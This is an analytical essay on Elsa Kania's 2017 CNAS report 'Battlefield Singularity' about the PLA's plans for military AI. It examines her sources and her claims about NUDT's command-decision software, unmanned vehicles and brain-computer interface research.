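# Elsa Kania's "Battlefield Singularity" and its account of China's National University of Defense Technology

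## What is "Battlefield Singularity", and how was it researched?

*Battlefield Singularity*, by Elsa Kania, is a report on how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), think about artificial intelligence and plan to use it in war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on November 28, 2017. The title refers to a point, described in some Chinese military writing, at which combat moves too fast for human thought to keep pace. Kania worked mostly from published Chinese-language material and offered the report as a baseline for later research.

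### The author and the moment

In 2017 Kania was an adjunct fellow in CNAS's technology and national security program. She had graduated from Harvard College, where she won a prize for a thesis on the PLA's evolving ideas about information warfare, the military's previous technological preoccupation. She had also studied in Beijing and spoke fluent Mandarin, so she could read the sources in the original. Her biography in the report lists earlier work at the Department of Defense and the security company FireEye. A later biography, which Erickson (2021) printed in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf*, describes these as a summer analyst's job and an internship, respectively.

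At the time, the Pentagon was trying to work out what AI meant for its lead over other militaries. Its answer was called the Third Offset. An "offset" is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's other strengths, such as numbers. The second offset had rested on precision weapons, stealth and information technology. The third was supposed to rest on AI, robotics, autonomous control, advanced computing and big data. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who promoted it, spoke of learning machines, several forms of teamwork between people and machines, and autonomous weapons, all on one network. Work had also co-written a 2014 report on robotic warfare for CNAS, Kania's publisher, so the publisher had a connection to this strategy. The staff of Project Maven, a related but more concrete effort, were developing software to process drone video and aimed to have an algorithm in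 a war zone by the end of 2017.

China's most important AI event of the year was the release in July of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan by the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council wanted China to be the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The plan also listed military uses: support for command decisions, defense equipment, and "military deduction", a term that Kania takes to cover planning, war-gaming and simulation. China would pursue these through military-civil fusion, the national strategy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. Much of the report's urgency comes from the fact that the plan publicly tied AI to national defense at the highest level of government. Paul Scharre, who directed the CNAS program and wrote the preface, mentioned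 the plan alongside Vladimir Putin's remark that September that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

### The PLA and NUDT

The PLA comprises all of China's main armed services and belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. Allen and Chen describe it as the Party's army in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Academic Institutions*, a study for a US Air Force research institute. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs, commands it. Starting at the end of 2015, Xi reorganized the whole force. He replaced the general departments with smaller bodies directly under the CMC, replaced the military regions with theater commands, and created a Strategic Support Force, which took over space, cyber and electronic warfare. Many of the institutes in Kania's report were changing hands as she wrote it, so she often refers to a "former" General Staff Department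 or a "former" General Armaments Department.

Military education went through the same upheaval. Allen and Gao (2023), in *PLA Officer Cadet Recruitment*, count 63 officer academies before 2017 and 34 after. Several of the old academies had reported to a regional command, but a Jamestown Foundation table of the current academies shows none that do.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in the southern city of Changsha, came out of this larger than before. It is a military university for science and engineering, directly under the CMC, and outside China it is probably best known for the Tianhe supercomputers. The US Commerce Department put it on its Entity List, which restricts exports, in 2015. According to the National University of Defense Technology's own timeline, it began in Harbin in 1953 as the PLA's Military Academy of Engineering, moved to Changsha in 1970 and took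 its present name in 1978. In 2017 the PLA rebuilt it from six institutions:

- the existing NUDT
- the University of International Relations
- the National Defense Information Institute
- the Xi'an Communication Institute
- the College of Electronic Engineering
- the College of Meteorology and Oceanography of the PLA University of Science and Technology

The university also absorbed the Sixty-Third Research Institute. The appendix to Kania's report still lists the institute under the CMC's Equipment Development Department, which suggests how quickly the organizational structure was changing. The university now reports more than 4,000 faculty and 14 colleges and institutes.

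One of these is a College of Intelligence Science and Technology, where "intelligence" means AI, not spying. Its origin is unclear, as the university's timeline has no entry for it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's notice *智能机器人系统的自主学习技术* (2017), for a talk that April on how robots learn, still lists the speaker, NUDT robotics professor Xu Xin, under a College of Mechatronics and Automation. This is consistent with the new college having been formed in the 2017 rebuilding and having taken over at least part of the older one. But the notice establishes only that the older college still existed in April 2017, and confirming the rest would require a list of the new college's founding units.

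### What is in the report

The report has 46 pages of text, a three-page appendix, and 335 endnotes. More than half of the text is about China. Kania covers the national AI plans, what PLA authors write about AI in war, and military-civil fusion. The longest part is a catalog of possible military applications, which starts with drones, robot boats and missiles and goes on to intelligence analysis, cyber operations, war-gaming and support for commanders. It is ordered roughly by the PLA's apparent progress, with the nearest applications first. Kania then compares the American and Chinese approaches and makes recommendations to the US government. The conclusion consists largely of twelve open questions. The appendix lists Chinese institutions that do relevant research, and one of its twelve entries is for NUDT.

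Kania uses "AI" to mean narrow AI, which is designed for particular tasks, as opposed to general intelligence. Her definition is otherwise very broad. It covers expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists) and machine learning, including neural networks and deep learning. It also covers related fields such as computer vision, language processing, robotic swarms and human-robot interaction. She says she will name the technique where it matters.

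"Battlefield Singularity" counts both a planning aid with hand-written rules and a deep neural network as AI. This broad definition is reasonable for a survey, but a reader who thinks mainly of neural networks will picture something more advanced than a given source supports. The Chinese vocabulary adds to the confusion. Kania translates 智能化 as "intelligentized" but notes in a footnote that it could also be translated as "smart", and Chinese authors apply it to both autonomous drones and "smart" devices.

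### How Kania worked

The report grew out of Kania's earlier writing on the subject, and an endnote lists four pieces. Two are articles for the magazine *The National Interest*, from February and March 2017, on the contest between China and the United States in AI. In February 2017 Kania also testified on Chinese unmanned systems and military AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In June she published an article with The Strategy Bridge, its title beginning with *数字化* ("digitalization"), on the PLA's path from networked to AI-centered warfare. Much of that article's text and sourcing reappears in the report, including most of the passage on the singularity. The article does not include the report's catalog of applications, detailed comparison with the United States or recommendations.

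Kania used open-source analysis. She read what Chinese institutions publish and built her account from several kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

Official plans are the foundation of Kania's research. She takes the goals, the intended uses and the names of the agencies responsible for carrying them out from the State Council's plan and its predecessors. These documents are very good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to pursue, but they don't show that anyone has built anything.

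For ideas about future war, Kania draws on the PLA's newspapers and websites, especially *PLA Daily* and China Military Online, where officers and military academics publish short, often speculative pieces. She attributes the idea of a battlefield singularity, which gives the report its title, to "certain PLA thinkers", but the endnotes to the passages that introduce it all cite one article, published in March 2016 by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. The article shows that a military academic could publish this idea in an official outlet, but not that the generals share it, and Kania does not claim that they do.

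Military journals are closer to doctrine. *China Military Science* is published by the Academy of Military Science, which directly supports the CMC and formulates strategy and doctrine. Kania relies repeatedly on the journal's summary of a 2016 workshop about AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Leading thinkers from the academy, the National Defense University and NUDT took part. Their participation shows that the people who write Chinese doctrine had taken up the subject, but not that they had agreed on anything. Engineering papers in technical journals can show which method a team tried, but rarely whether any unit received the result.

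To find the institutes working on drone swarms, Kania searched the patents available through Google for terms related to swarming. The resulting list includes institutes of the state electronics group CETC, the missile maker CASIC, the Harbin Institute of Technology, and Tsinghua and Beihang universities. A patent is more specific evidence than a newspaper column because it ties a method to a named institution and a date, but it does not show that the method works or that the PLA has bought it. A keyword search also finds only the teams that publish and use the keyword. Kania thinks it likely that some research has left no trace in open sources.

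Kania also used two first-hand sources. She spoke with PLA academics, including some from the National Defense University, which educates officers. She reports that they knew the concept of AI-centered warfare and that some instructors had begun to bring AI into their teaching. These conversations are a useful check on the newspapers because they show that the idea was not confined to the opinion pages. But she gives no names or dates, so nobody else can repeat the check. In August 2017, she visited the Military Museum in Beijing, where one exhibit depicted drone swarms used for reconnaissance, jamming, and an attack on an aircraft carrier. The exhibit is weak evidence of a weapons program, since a museum display costs very little and has to impress visitors. It does show that the curators thought an aircraft carrier was a natural target for a swarm.

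Some of the other material is plainly publicity, and Kania treats it with caution. When a CASIC designer told *China Daily* that future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of AI", she noted that the use of English suggested a Western audience and that there were no credible technical details. She is also cautious about a light show of 1,000 drones in Guangzhou, because its real sophistication and any link to the military were unclear. She tells the reader when she has found only one source for something, as with a CMC expert group on unmanned systems.

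### The limits Kania states

Kania acknowledges the main weaknesses, several of them in footnotes. The PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy in 2017, only a general emphasis on military innovation. She uses "the PLA" without implying that its leaders held one view, and she thinks technical officers and commanders probably differed. She could not judge how sophisticated the reported systems were without more technical information. In the conclusion, she calls her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative".

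The body of "Battlefield Singularity" contains many statements about what the PLA intends. Because there was no official strategy document to read, these statements are inferences from plans, speeches and articles by people who may well disagree with one another.

The withheld sources are a more awkward problem. Kania writes that certain sources and details are "available upon request", and several endnotes say little more than that. Four of them support statements that the PLA or its navy is funding research on human-machine integration, data links and deep learning for groups of drones, the "intelligent control" of ships, and new forms of sensing and data fusion. Funding is about the best evidence of intent that open sources can offer, because money is limited and opinion pieces are easy to publish. So readers have to trust Kania, or write to her, about the claims that would best show that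 the PLA is acting on these ideas, not just discussing them. She may have withheld some sources for a practical reason, since Chinese web pages do disappear. The page behind her statement that the speech-recognition company iFlytek was working with the PLA had gone offline by the time the report came out, and Kania offered the original document on request.

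## What does the report say the PLA wants from AI?

In Kania's account, the PLA wants AI partly because it missed the previous technological revolution. The United States built precision weapons and networked forces while the PLA was still struggling to mechanize. Kania argues that Chinese strategists now fear another "generational gap" with the US military, which they see as a likely opponent and measure themselves against. They also see an opportunity, because China is much closer to the lead in AI than it was in information technology.

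This changes the strategies open to the PLA. Since the 1990s it had worked on "trump card" weapons, which target particular weaknesses in American forces and suit a side that expects to stay behind. Kania thinks the PLA now hopes to overtake the United States. A phrase that recurs in its writings, 弯道超车, literally means passing another car on a bend. AI is supposed to be the bend, where a trailing driver can get ahead despite having little chance on the straight.

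Both times Kania mentions the fear of a new gap, she cites the *China Military Science* summary of the AlphaGo workshop. The summary is a serious source, but people at a workshop on AI are likely to think that falling behind in AI would be a disaster.

### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls today's warfare "informatized" (信息化), meaning it depends on information technology and networks. In "intelligentized" (智能化) warfare, AI would be equally central. In 2015, Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed the General Staff Department's informatization work, described a path from digitalization to networkization to intelligentization. By 2017, in Kania's assessment, the PLA had put information technology into its equipment and was gradually networking that equipment together.

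The second stage creates a problem for the third to solve. Once sensors share a network, they produce more data than a headquarters can read, which a *PLA Daily* article from February 2017 called a "bottleneck" for commanders. AI would sort the data and speed up decisions. This is the most practical case for intelligentization in the report, and it doesn't depend on combat between robots.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, expected AI to change how military units organize, fight and equip themselves. In March 2017, as a delegate to the National People's Congress, he said the world was on the eve of a new technological revolution and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" His view carries weight because his commission guides military research and shares responsibility for carrying out the national AI plan. However, the head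 of a research commission would be likely to think that research will decide the next war.

Kania also found more cautious views. In September 2017, Li Renbo and Huang Jin wrote on China Military Online that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should apply it where there was an actual military need.

### From a board game to command in war

The PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania writes that it drew lessons about AI from a Go match. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so people had long thought that strong play required human intuition. PLA strategists concluded that a machine could now do something like a commander's thinking, and perhaps do it better. In June 2017 two writers in *PLA Daily* explicitly compared the board to a battlefield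 and the player to a commander.

The best evidence that this went beyond newspaper columns is an article by the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* in August 2016, within five months of AlphaGo's match. The department wrote that AlphaGo's victory had shown the "tremendous potential" of AI in command, planning and decision support, and it called for AI in the PLA's new joint command system.

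PLA researchers also had an American program to study, Deep Green, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in the 2000s. It was meant to generate possible courses of action for a commander and predict how each would turn out. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led war-gaming research at the PLA's National Defense University, analyzed it in a July 2016 lecture. Such a system leaves the decision to the commander, which is a more modest goal than the talk of AlphaGo might suggest.

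Go is an imperfect analogy for war. A Go player sees every stone, the rules never change, and nobody disputes who won. AlphaGo could therefore practice by playing about 30 million games against itself, all of them real games of Go. A commander often doesn't know where the enemy is, the enemy is trying to deceive him, and he can't fight the same war twice. A simulator lets a program practice repeatedly, but its designers have to guess how the enemy will behave, and the program may only learn to beat the enemy they imagined.

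Kania writes that complete data on one's own forces are hard to collect, and that complete data on an opponent's forces are even harder to get. She says PLA researchers had noticed this problem too. She adds that Chinese experts still thought the "art of command" could not be automated, at least for the time being.

The general objection appeared in print in China soon after the match. *奇点降临* ("The Singularity Arrives", 2016), an article in a Chinese science journal, explained that most scientists were relaxed about AI because it had overtaken people only in a few fields with clear goals and rules. The article's own view is much more excited. AlphaGo's win was good evidence that a machine can find strong moves in a well-defined problem, but much of a commander's work is working out what the problem is.

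The analogy with Go works better for training. PLA commentators wanted AI opponents that would surprise officers in exercises, as AlphaGo had surprised professional players. Exercises have rules, as Go does, and an unexpected move is useful in them even if no real enemy would make it.

### Chen Hanghui's singularity

The report takes its title phrase from Chen Hanghui's article, which appeared on China Military Online on March 18, 2016, three days after the last game. "Singularity" was already fashionable. In *奇点降临* it means the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence in general, an idea the article describes as wildly hyped. Chen used the word more narrowly, for the pace of combat.

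The argument starts from the "OODA loop", the American colonel John Boyd's term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has responded to the last move. Suppose both sides use AI to find targets and propose attacks, but one side waits for an officer to approve each attack. That officer is "in the loop", and the other side can fire while he decides. To keep up, his side will be tempted to let the machine proceed unless he stops it. He is then "on the loop", meaning that he keeps the final authority but no longer makes each decision. Chen expected machines to become the main fighters eventually, with people as planners, administrators and commanders.

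Kania points out that air defense and shipborne missile defense are already highly automated, so the argument isn't purely speculative. But a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, may have little real control, because an engagement could end before the supervisor has understood it. Even an officer who approves every strike may depend on intelligence that a machine has selected, and Kania asks whether that officer is really in the loop.

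The report distinguishes less carefully between humans being "on" the loop and "out of" it. In Chen's model, people keep ultimate authority. Yet Kania writes that some in the PLA recognize that future warfare could require taking humans *out* of the loop, which is a much stronger claim. She cites no source for that sentence, and in a footnote she doubts that the PLA had reached any consensus. Readers who remember only the title could easily think that Chinese officers had endorsed fully autonomous war.

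Officially, however, China called for international regulation of fully autonomous weapons in a paper its diplomats submitted at a UN conference in December 2016. Kania welcomed this but was skeptical, because the PLA tends to treat international law as a tool against opponents and because its officers had written little about the ethics of such weapons.

### Would PLA commanders trust a machine?

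PLA commanders like to keep decisions at the top. When information technology let senior officers communicate directly with units far below them, some used it to bypass everyone in between, a practice called "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Kania sees this as a possible sign of distrust. The Party also worries about its soldiers' loyalty, which is why the PLA spends so much effort on political education.

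Kania draws two opposite predictions from this culture. The first is that the PLA will favor automation. A general who distrusts his subordinates may prefer software, which can't take bribes and presumably has no political opinions. The PLA also favors a "scientific" approach to command. In March 2017, Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming wrote that big data could help commanders see through the fog of war. Robert Work had similarly predicted that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

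The second prediction is that commanders who are unwilling to delegate decisions to lower-ranking officers will also be unwilling to delegate them to software. The CMC keeps missile, space and cyber forces under its direct control, and it may not want software making decisions about them. Software can also embarrass the Party. In 2017 Tencent shut down two chatbots after they called the Party corrupt and incompetent.

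Only the first prediction appears in Kania's June 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge. By November she had added the second, and the point that the PLA's personnel problems could hinder its use of AI, since automated systems often need better-trained people. These additions make the argument much better, though less striking. She credits the analyst John Costello with raising the point about personnel.

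There was not enough evidence to tell which prediction was right. Both are based on the same facts about how PLA officers treat other people, without evidence of how they treat machines. Choosing between them would require records of exercises in which a commander either let a system act alone or insisted on approving each step. Kania had mostly articles and speeches, and she notes that very few studies of Chinese command culture existed. She thought "full" autonomy was unlikely to come soon, because of the habit of central control and because officers such as Liu saw a combination of human and machine intelligence as the highest form of intelligence. Beyond that, she considered it too early to say.

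Both predictions could also be right at different levels of command. A general can let a machine do a captain's job without giving up any authority, especially if he approved the machine's rules. *Minds at War*, Kania's later article about cognitive science and biotechnology in the PLA, describes researchers who made a similar distinction. They thought automation would eventually be necessary in tactical decisions, but that people had to control strategy, with AI in a supporting role. Other Chinese scholars warned against autonomous decision-making altogether.

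### The five areas of application

Kania groups the PLA's projects into five areas, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first area, unmanned systems, has the most results. CETC flew a swarm of 67 small fixed-wing drones in November 2016 and one of 119 in June 2017. Kania considers this a significant advance, but the number of drones is little evidence of how a swarm would cope with jamming or enemy fire. Media coverage of the first test included a computer-animated sequence of a swarm destroying a missile launcher. Kania later wrote in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that weapons advertised as "intelligentized" had so far built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

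The second area is the processing of intelligence and sensor data. The clearest dated example is the license that the company iFlytek received in 2014 to do business with the PLA. Its speech recognition could be useful to intelligence analysts, but the license shows only that the company was allowed to sell to the PLA.

For information warfare, which includes cyber and electronic warfare, the report lists mainly research papers and patents. One patent document, from a CETC institute in September 2015, describes a way to detect intruders on a mobile network with deep learning, which is ordinary defensive work. Kania presents the more alarming uses, such as psychological operations tailored to individuals, as things the PLA might do later.

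The fourth area is war-gaming, simulation and training. In September 2017 an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams 7 to 1 in a war-game at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. This is better evidence than most of the examples because the system competed against people, but it has the same limits as AlphaGo's result because the war-game was also a game with rules.

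The last area is support for command decisions. The main example is a system from Liu Zhong's team at NUDT, which some units had reportedly received by December 2015.

Kania thought the PLA was more interested in using AI for war-gaming, training and command than the US military was, which had concentrated on narrower tasks with immediate uses, such as those of Project Maven. One reason is that the PLA lacks combat experience and hopes simulation can partly make up for that. Command support, the application that most excited PLA strategists after AlphaGo, was probably among the furthest away, since the report's catalog lists it last, after the nearer-term uses. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, still found it impossible to measure accurately how much AI the PLA's forces had adopted.

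### Military-civil fusion

Private companies were doing much of the best AI research, and Kania presents military-civil fusion as the PLA's way to get access to it. In early 2017 the Party set up a commission under Xi to direct the strategy, and that August the science ministry and Liu's commission issued a joint plan for it. Universities and companies were also founding joint laboratories. Some people already had both civilian and military roles, such as Li Deyi, a PLA major general who chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and worked on self-driving cars.

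Kania treats this as a potential structural advantage over the United States, where some technology companies did not want to work with the Pentagon. But she describes serious obstacles. The PLA preferred to buy from state defense firms, private companies struggled to meet military standards, and some of them were not eager to cooperate either. Some technology is also harder to transfer. A translation program can be useful to an intelligence unit almost at once, while an image-recognition system may need retraining on military data, which the PLA would first have to collect and share even if it had access to Baidu's engineers. The new institutions show how much the leadership wanted fusion, but most were less than a year old when the report came out, so there was little evidence yet of whether it worked.

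### How Kania later revised the concept

Kania returned to intelligentized warfare in a 2021 article for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. She again argues that PLA leaders believe the form of warfare is changing and want to overtake the United States as it does. This time she also examines how well academic theories of military innovation fit China. Scholars disagree about whether armed forces change mainly because of foreign rivals, civilian pressure or reformers in their own ranks.

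She is also more openly unsure what "intelligentization" means. She writes that PLA authors use the word in different and sometimes inconsistent ways, and that her own understanding had changed since early 2017. The concept had also broadened. The Chinese articles she cites discuss 5G networks, a military "internet of things" and data as the "lifeblood" of warfare, and the title of one describes military intelligentization as "not merely" AI.

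Kania now says outright that she does not consider Chen's article on the singularity official or entirely authoritative, though she had seen similar views in other Chinese sources. She also notes that the vocabulary of being in, on or out of the loop comes from American debates. This makes it weaker evidence of a distinctively Chinese attitude to human control, because PLA authors may simply have been following those debates.

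By then the word had entered national planning. The Five-Year Plan for 2021–2025 called for the military to speed up the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The plan has the PLA pursue all three together, whereas Wang had described them as successive stages. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from a Georgetown University research center, the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and kept its definitions vague on purpose.

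## What does Kania say about NUDT, and on what evidence?

*Battlefield Singularity* says very little about NUDT. Kania devotes a paragraph to one of its research teams, names the university among the entrants in two contests for unmanned vehicles, and gives it an entry in the appendix. Her endnotes also cite a newspaper article, a journal article and a patent by NUDT staff. She made her claims about brain-computer interfaces at NUDT in a separate article, published just over two years later.

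### Liu Zhong's "external brain"

Kania's most detailed example is the work of Liu Zhong, the chief engineer of NUDT's college of information systems and management. From 2006, Liu's team at the university's Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering worked on making the PLA's command-and-control systems more "intelligentized". Commanders use the software and networks in these systems to follow a battle and give orders. The team wanted to speed up planning and decisions. Kania writes that by December 2015 the team had reportedly finished an advanced new system, and that some units had received it on at least an experimental basis.

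Liu's admirers called the work an "external brain" (外脑) for commanders, a metaphor for decision-support software. Readers who know what Kania later wrote about other NUDT researchers could easily misunderstand the phrase, but she describes nothing in this system that reads brain signals.

Kania says she bases her account of this progress on media reports. Her endnote to the first mention of it cites two profiles of Liu. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published one on December 28, 2015, under a headline about building a powerful "external brain". The state news agency Xinhua published the other, whose Chinese title describes it as a collection of stories about Professor Liu. (Kania dates it December 15, but its web address contains the date December 30.) Both profiles are admiring and appeared in the same month, so they look like one publicity effort, and the second adds little evidence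 to the first.

Such profiles are reasonable evidence that Liu ran a command-systems project and that the PLA was proud of it. They are much weaker evidence of how well the system worked, because the writers wanted to honor Liu and could hardly publish technical details of a military command system. We also can't infer much from the word "AI", since Kania's definition includes programs that follow hand-written rules. Deep learning took off only around 2012, six years into Liu's project, so much of the system may have been conventional planning software.

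Kania acknowledges that there is no detailed information about how "intelligentized" the system is or what it does. But in the same sentence she concludes that the achievement indicates the PLA "could be on track" to make such advances in command decision-making for joint operations, in which several services fight under one command.

I don't think the conclusion follows, even with the "could". If nobody outside the PLA knows how much AI the system contains, its delivery can't show much about the PLA's progress in AI. If the profiles are right, it would show that NUDT could move research software from the laboratory into a unit, which is a real accomplishment. Joint operations are also harder than a trial in a few units, because the software needs data from every service. In a footnote elsewhere in the report, Kania warns that the PLA's services and bureaucracies keep their data and systems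 apart.

Better evidence would include a description of the tasks the software took over, or results from an exercise in which only some staffs used it.

### Ground vehicles and drones

NUDT's work on unmanned vehicles is easier to confirm, though Kania says less about it. In 2010 the National Natural Science Foundation of China organized a challenge for self-driving cars. NUDT, two other military institutions, and civilian universities such as Xi'an Jiaotong took part. In the fall of 2016 the PLA Army's Equipment Department held a contest for unmanned ground systems, with tasks such as battlefield reconnaissance. NUDT researchers entered again, along with teams from the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Academy of Armored Forces Engineering, which had also competed in 2010.

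Kania cites the foundation's website for the first contest and a China Military Online report for the second. Both should be reliable on who entered, since an organizer has little reason to invent participants. They show that NUDT was working on ground robots at both ends of a six-year period, and that by 2016 it was showing them to a likely customer. Kania doesn't report how NUDT placed in either contest, so the entries don't show how good its vehicles were. She adds that the army may already have fielded several unmanned combat vehicles on a limited or experimental basis, but she doesn't connect them to NUDT.

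The drone research appears only in the endnotes. One source is a 2010 survey of autonomous control for drones, which Zhu Huayong, Niu Yifeng and two colleagues published in NUDT's own journal. The other is an NUDT patent document from September 2016, with Niu as the first-named inventor. It describes a way for one operator to control several drones through "multi-modal natural interactions", which presumably means some combination of channels such as speech and gesture.

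Kania cites these two documents in discussing human control, where she finds it "telling" that PLA theorists "are starting to" distinguish between humans "in" and "on" the loop. The documents do support a connection between NUDT and this distinction, but the 2010 article was seven years old when her report came out, so the distinction was not new. Both documents were also written by engineers about control systems, and Niu worked on both, so they are evidence about one research group more than about the PLA.

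Such a group has a practical reason to care about supervision. One person can steer one drone, but six drones have to fly themselves most of the time while the operator watches for trouble. Keeping a human "on the loop" is therefore close to a requirement of the job, whatever the engineers think about autonomous killing. The 2010 article is still more interesting than Kania makes it sound, because it shows that people at NUDT were thinking about autonomous control six years before AlphaGo's match and Chen Hanghui's article on the singularity.

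The drones in a swarm coordinate among themselves, so a group of drones under one operator is not necessarily a swarm. Kania's list of institutions that appeared to be working on swarms does not include NUDT, so it can't be cited as evidence that NUDT was doing swarm research. The omission is also very weak evidence that NUDT had no such research, because her patent search could easily have missed relevant work.

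### The appendix entry and Zhu Qichao

In the appendix, Kania writes that NUDT's Institute of Automation does a range of research on big data and AI and benefits from the university's National Key Laboratory for High-Performance Computing. (The Chinese name, 自动化学院, could also mean "College of Automation" and may be short for the older College of Mechatronics and Automation.) She adds that a number of NUDT researchers work on deep learning, computer vision, and parallel and distributed computing (splitting a calculation among many processors or machines). She mentions Liu's laboratory again.

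The entry's only dated fact is that NUDT's Computer Science Institute bought a dedicated deep-learning workstation in July 2017. This is a very small purchase to single out at a university famous for supercomputers. It suggests that some NUDT computer scientists were training neural networks, which was to be expected by 2017.

NUDT's entry is the only one of the twelve in the appendix without an endnote. Nothing in it is implausible, and the part about Liu has sources elsewhere in the report. But the report gives no source for checking the workstation claim or identifying the researchers Kania had in mind.

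NUDT also employs strategists, and Kania uses one of them, Zhu Qichao, as a source on military thought. Zhu directed the university's Center for National Security and Strategic Studies. In January 2017, he, Wang Jingling and Li Daguang published an article in *PLA Daily* on how AI "opens the door" to intelligentized warfare. Kania cites it for the view that data is the strategic resource of the information age, and again for the idea that automatically combining data from many sensors could give commanders a better picture of the battlefield.

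A third endnote lists an article with the same title and date on Xinhua's website, credited only to Li, who taught at the National Defense University. It is almost certainly the same piece, so anyone counting endnotes could mistake one newspaper article for separate statements from two military universities. NUDT scholars had also taken part in the AlphaGo workshop, so the university was clearly part of the debate about doctrine, but Zhu's opinions don't show what NUDT's engineers had built.

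### Brain-computer research in "Minds at War"

The main text and appendix of the 2017 report describe no brain-computer research at NUDT. Kania does mention a national laboratory for "brain-inspired" AI, which the University of Science and Technology of China was to lead, and an institute at the North China University of Technology whose assigned subjects included "military brain science".

Kania makes her claims about NUDT in *Minds at War*, published in January 2020 in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University. She writes that NUDT's Cognitive Science Basic Research Team, under Hu Dewen, had worked on brain-machine interfaces for more than 20 years. She says the technology could now operate a robot, drive a vehicle or control a computer by processing EEG signals. After the PLA's reforms, the team became part of NUDT's new institute for intelligent science.

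EEG, or electroencephalography, uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the electrical activity of large groups of brain cells. Software learns to recognize a few patterns in the signal, such as the response when a person looks at a particular flashing symbol, and turns each pattern into a command. The method requires no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. As a result, the user can usually send only simple commands, and rather slowly.

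This makes "drive a vehicle" hard to interpret. It could mean that a person steers continuously by brain signals, which would be remarkable. It could also mean that the person picks "left", "right" or "stop" while the vehicle does the rest, or only chooses a destination for a self-driving car. Kania gives no speeds, error rates or number of test subjects. Without them, readers can't judge whether the interface would be any use to a soldier under fire, who could use a joystick instead.

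Her source for the team's achievements is a China Military Online article from May 21, 2015, so the word "now" in her 2020 article refers to abilities that the PLA's own media had reported almost five years earlier. The 2015 article was already available when she wrote *Battlefield Singularity*, but she may not have found it or may have thought it outside the report's subject. The fact that she didn't mention the research in 2017 doesn't mean that it began later.

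Kania relies on a *PLA Daily* article from July 2019 for Hu's more recent views. Hu wanted the PLA to pay attention to artificial intelligence, biological intelligence and "hybrid" intelligence together, and saw combining human intelligence with capable machines as an important application. Kania adds that Hu had won an award for work on "brain networking and brain-computer interaction" and had received money from the National Key R&D Plan, a state research program, for work on combining human and robot intelligence. The grant is the more useful fact because it suggests official support beyond coverage in a friendly newspaper, but she doesn't give its size or results.

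NUDT also co-sponsored a national brain-computer interface competition. Kania supports this with good evidence, a document for the 2019 contest, which was held as part of the World Robot Conference. The sponsorship suggests that the university wanted a role in the wider field, where it could meet civilian researchers and perhaps recruit students, but it doesn't show that NUDT had a working military device.

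The most futuristic claim concerns a "combat brain" (作战大脑). According to a *PLA Daily* article from December 2017, NUDT scholars expected that "brain networking" could one day help commanders understand a battle and make decisions. The article's headline is a question about how far away brain networking is. Kania treats the idea as hypothetical, and she quotes Wu Haitao, a military medical researcher who was enthusiastic about it but admitted that the technology was "far from mature". Her experimental example, from Zhejiang University, is far simpler than a network of commanders. A person connected to a brain-machine interface guided a rat with electrodes in its brain through a maze.

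Kania's notes to these passages cite military news articles and the contest document but no scientific paper by Hu's team. After more than 20 years of research, the team should have published experiments that outsiders could examine. Because she cites none, her article establishes that NUDT had a long-running brain-computer program but gives little idea of what it could do.

The program was also one of several in the PLA. At the Information Engineering University, Tong Li was reportedly using brain signals to control a drone or robot. Wang Changyong, at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, was working both with EEG and with implants in macaques. Implants can pick up a clearer signal than scalp electrodes, but they require surgery, which few armies would want to perform on healthy soldiers.

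### Deterrence, genetics and target recognition

*Minds at War* also includes material about NUDT that has little to do with Hu's laboratory. Two of the university's scholars, Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming, wrote a 2014 book that did much to popularize the term 制脑权, which Kania translates as "mental dominance". The Chinese term literally refers to control of the brain, but the book's subtitle is about war in the age of global media. As Kania explains it, mental dominance means gaining an advantage in perception and decision-making, including through psychological operations, and doesn't depend on a brain-computer interface.

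Zeng and Shi also wrote about genetic weapons. Zeng discussed weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups as a possible new form of deterrence, and Shi predicted that genetic attacks would profoundly affect future wars. Kania finds this troubling, but she notes that some of these writings are vague, probably on purpose, about whether China should fear such weapons or develop them. These writings are evidence of what two NUDT scholars were willing to discuss in public, and Kania cites no NUDT program to develop such weapons.

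The best-documented NUDT research in the article is in genetics. People affiliated with the sequencing company BGI had worked with NUDT researchers on software for gene editing and on processing genetic data with the Tianhe supercomputers. Kania cites a 2017 paper that presents an interface for handling biomedical data on Tianhe-2 and a 2018 review of software for designing the guide molecules used in CRISPR gene editing. Both are ordinary topics in bioinformatics. She thinks the connection deserves scrutiny because a military university and a company with enormous genetic databases worked together while the PLA funded research on human enhancement. She does not claim that the papers describe military work.

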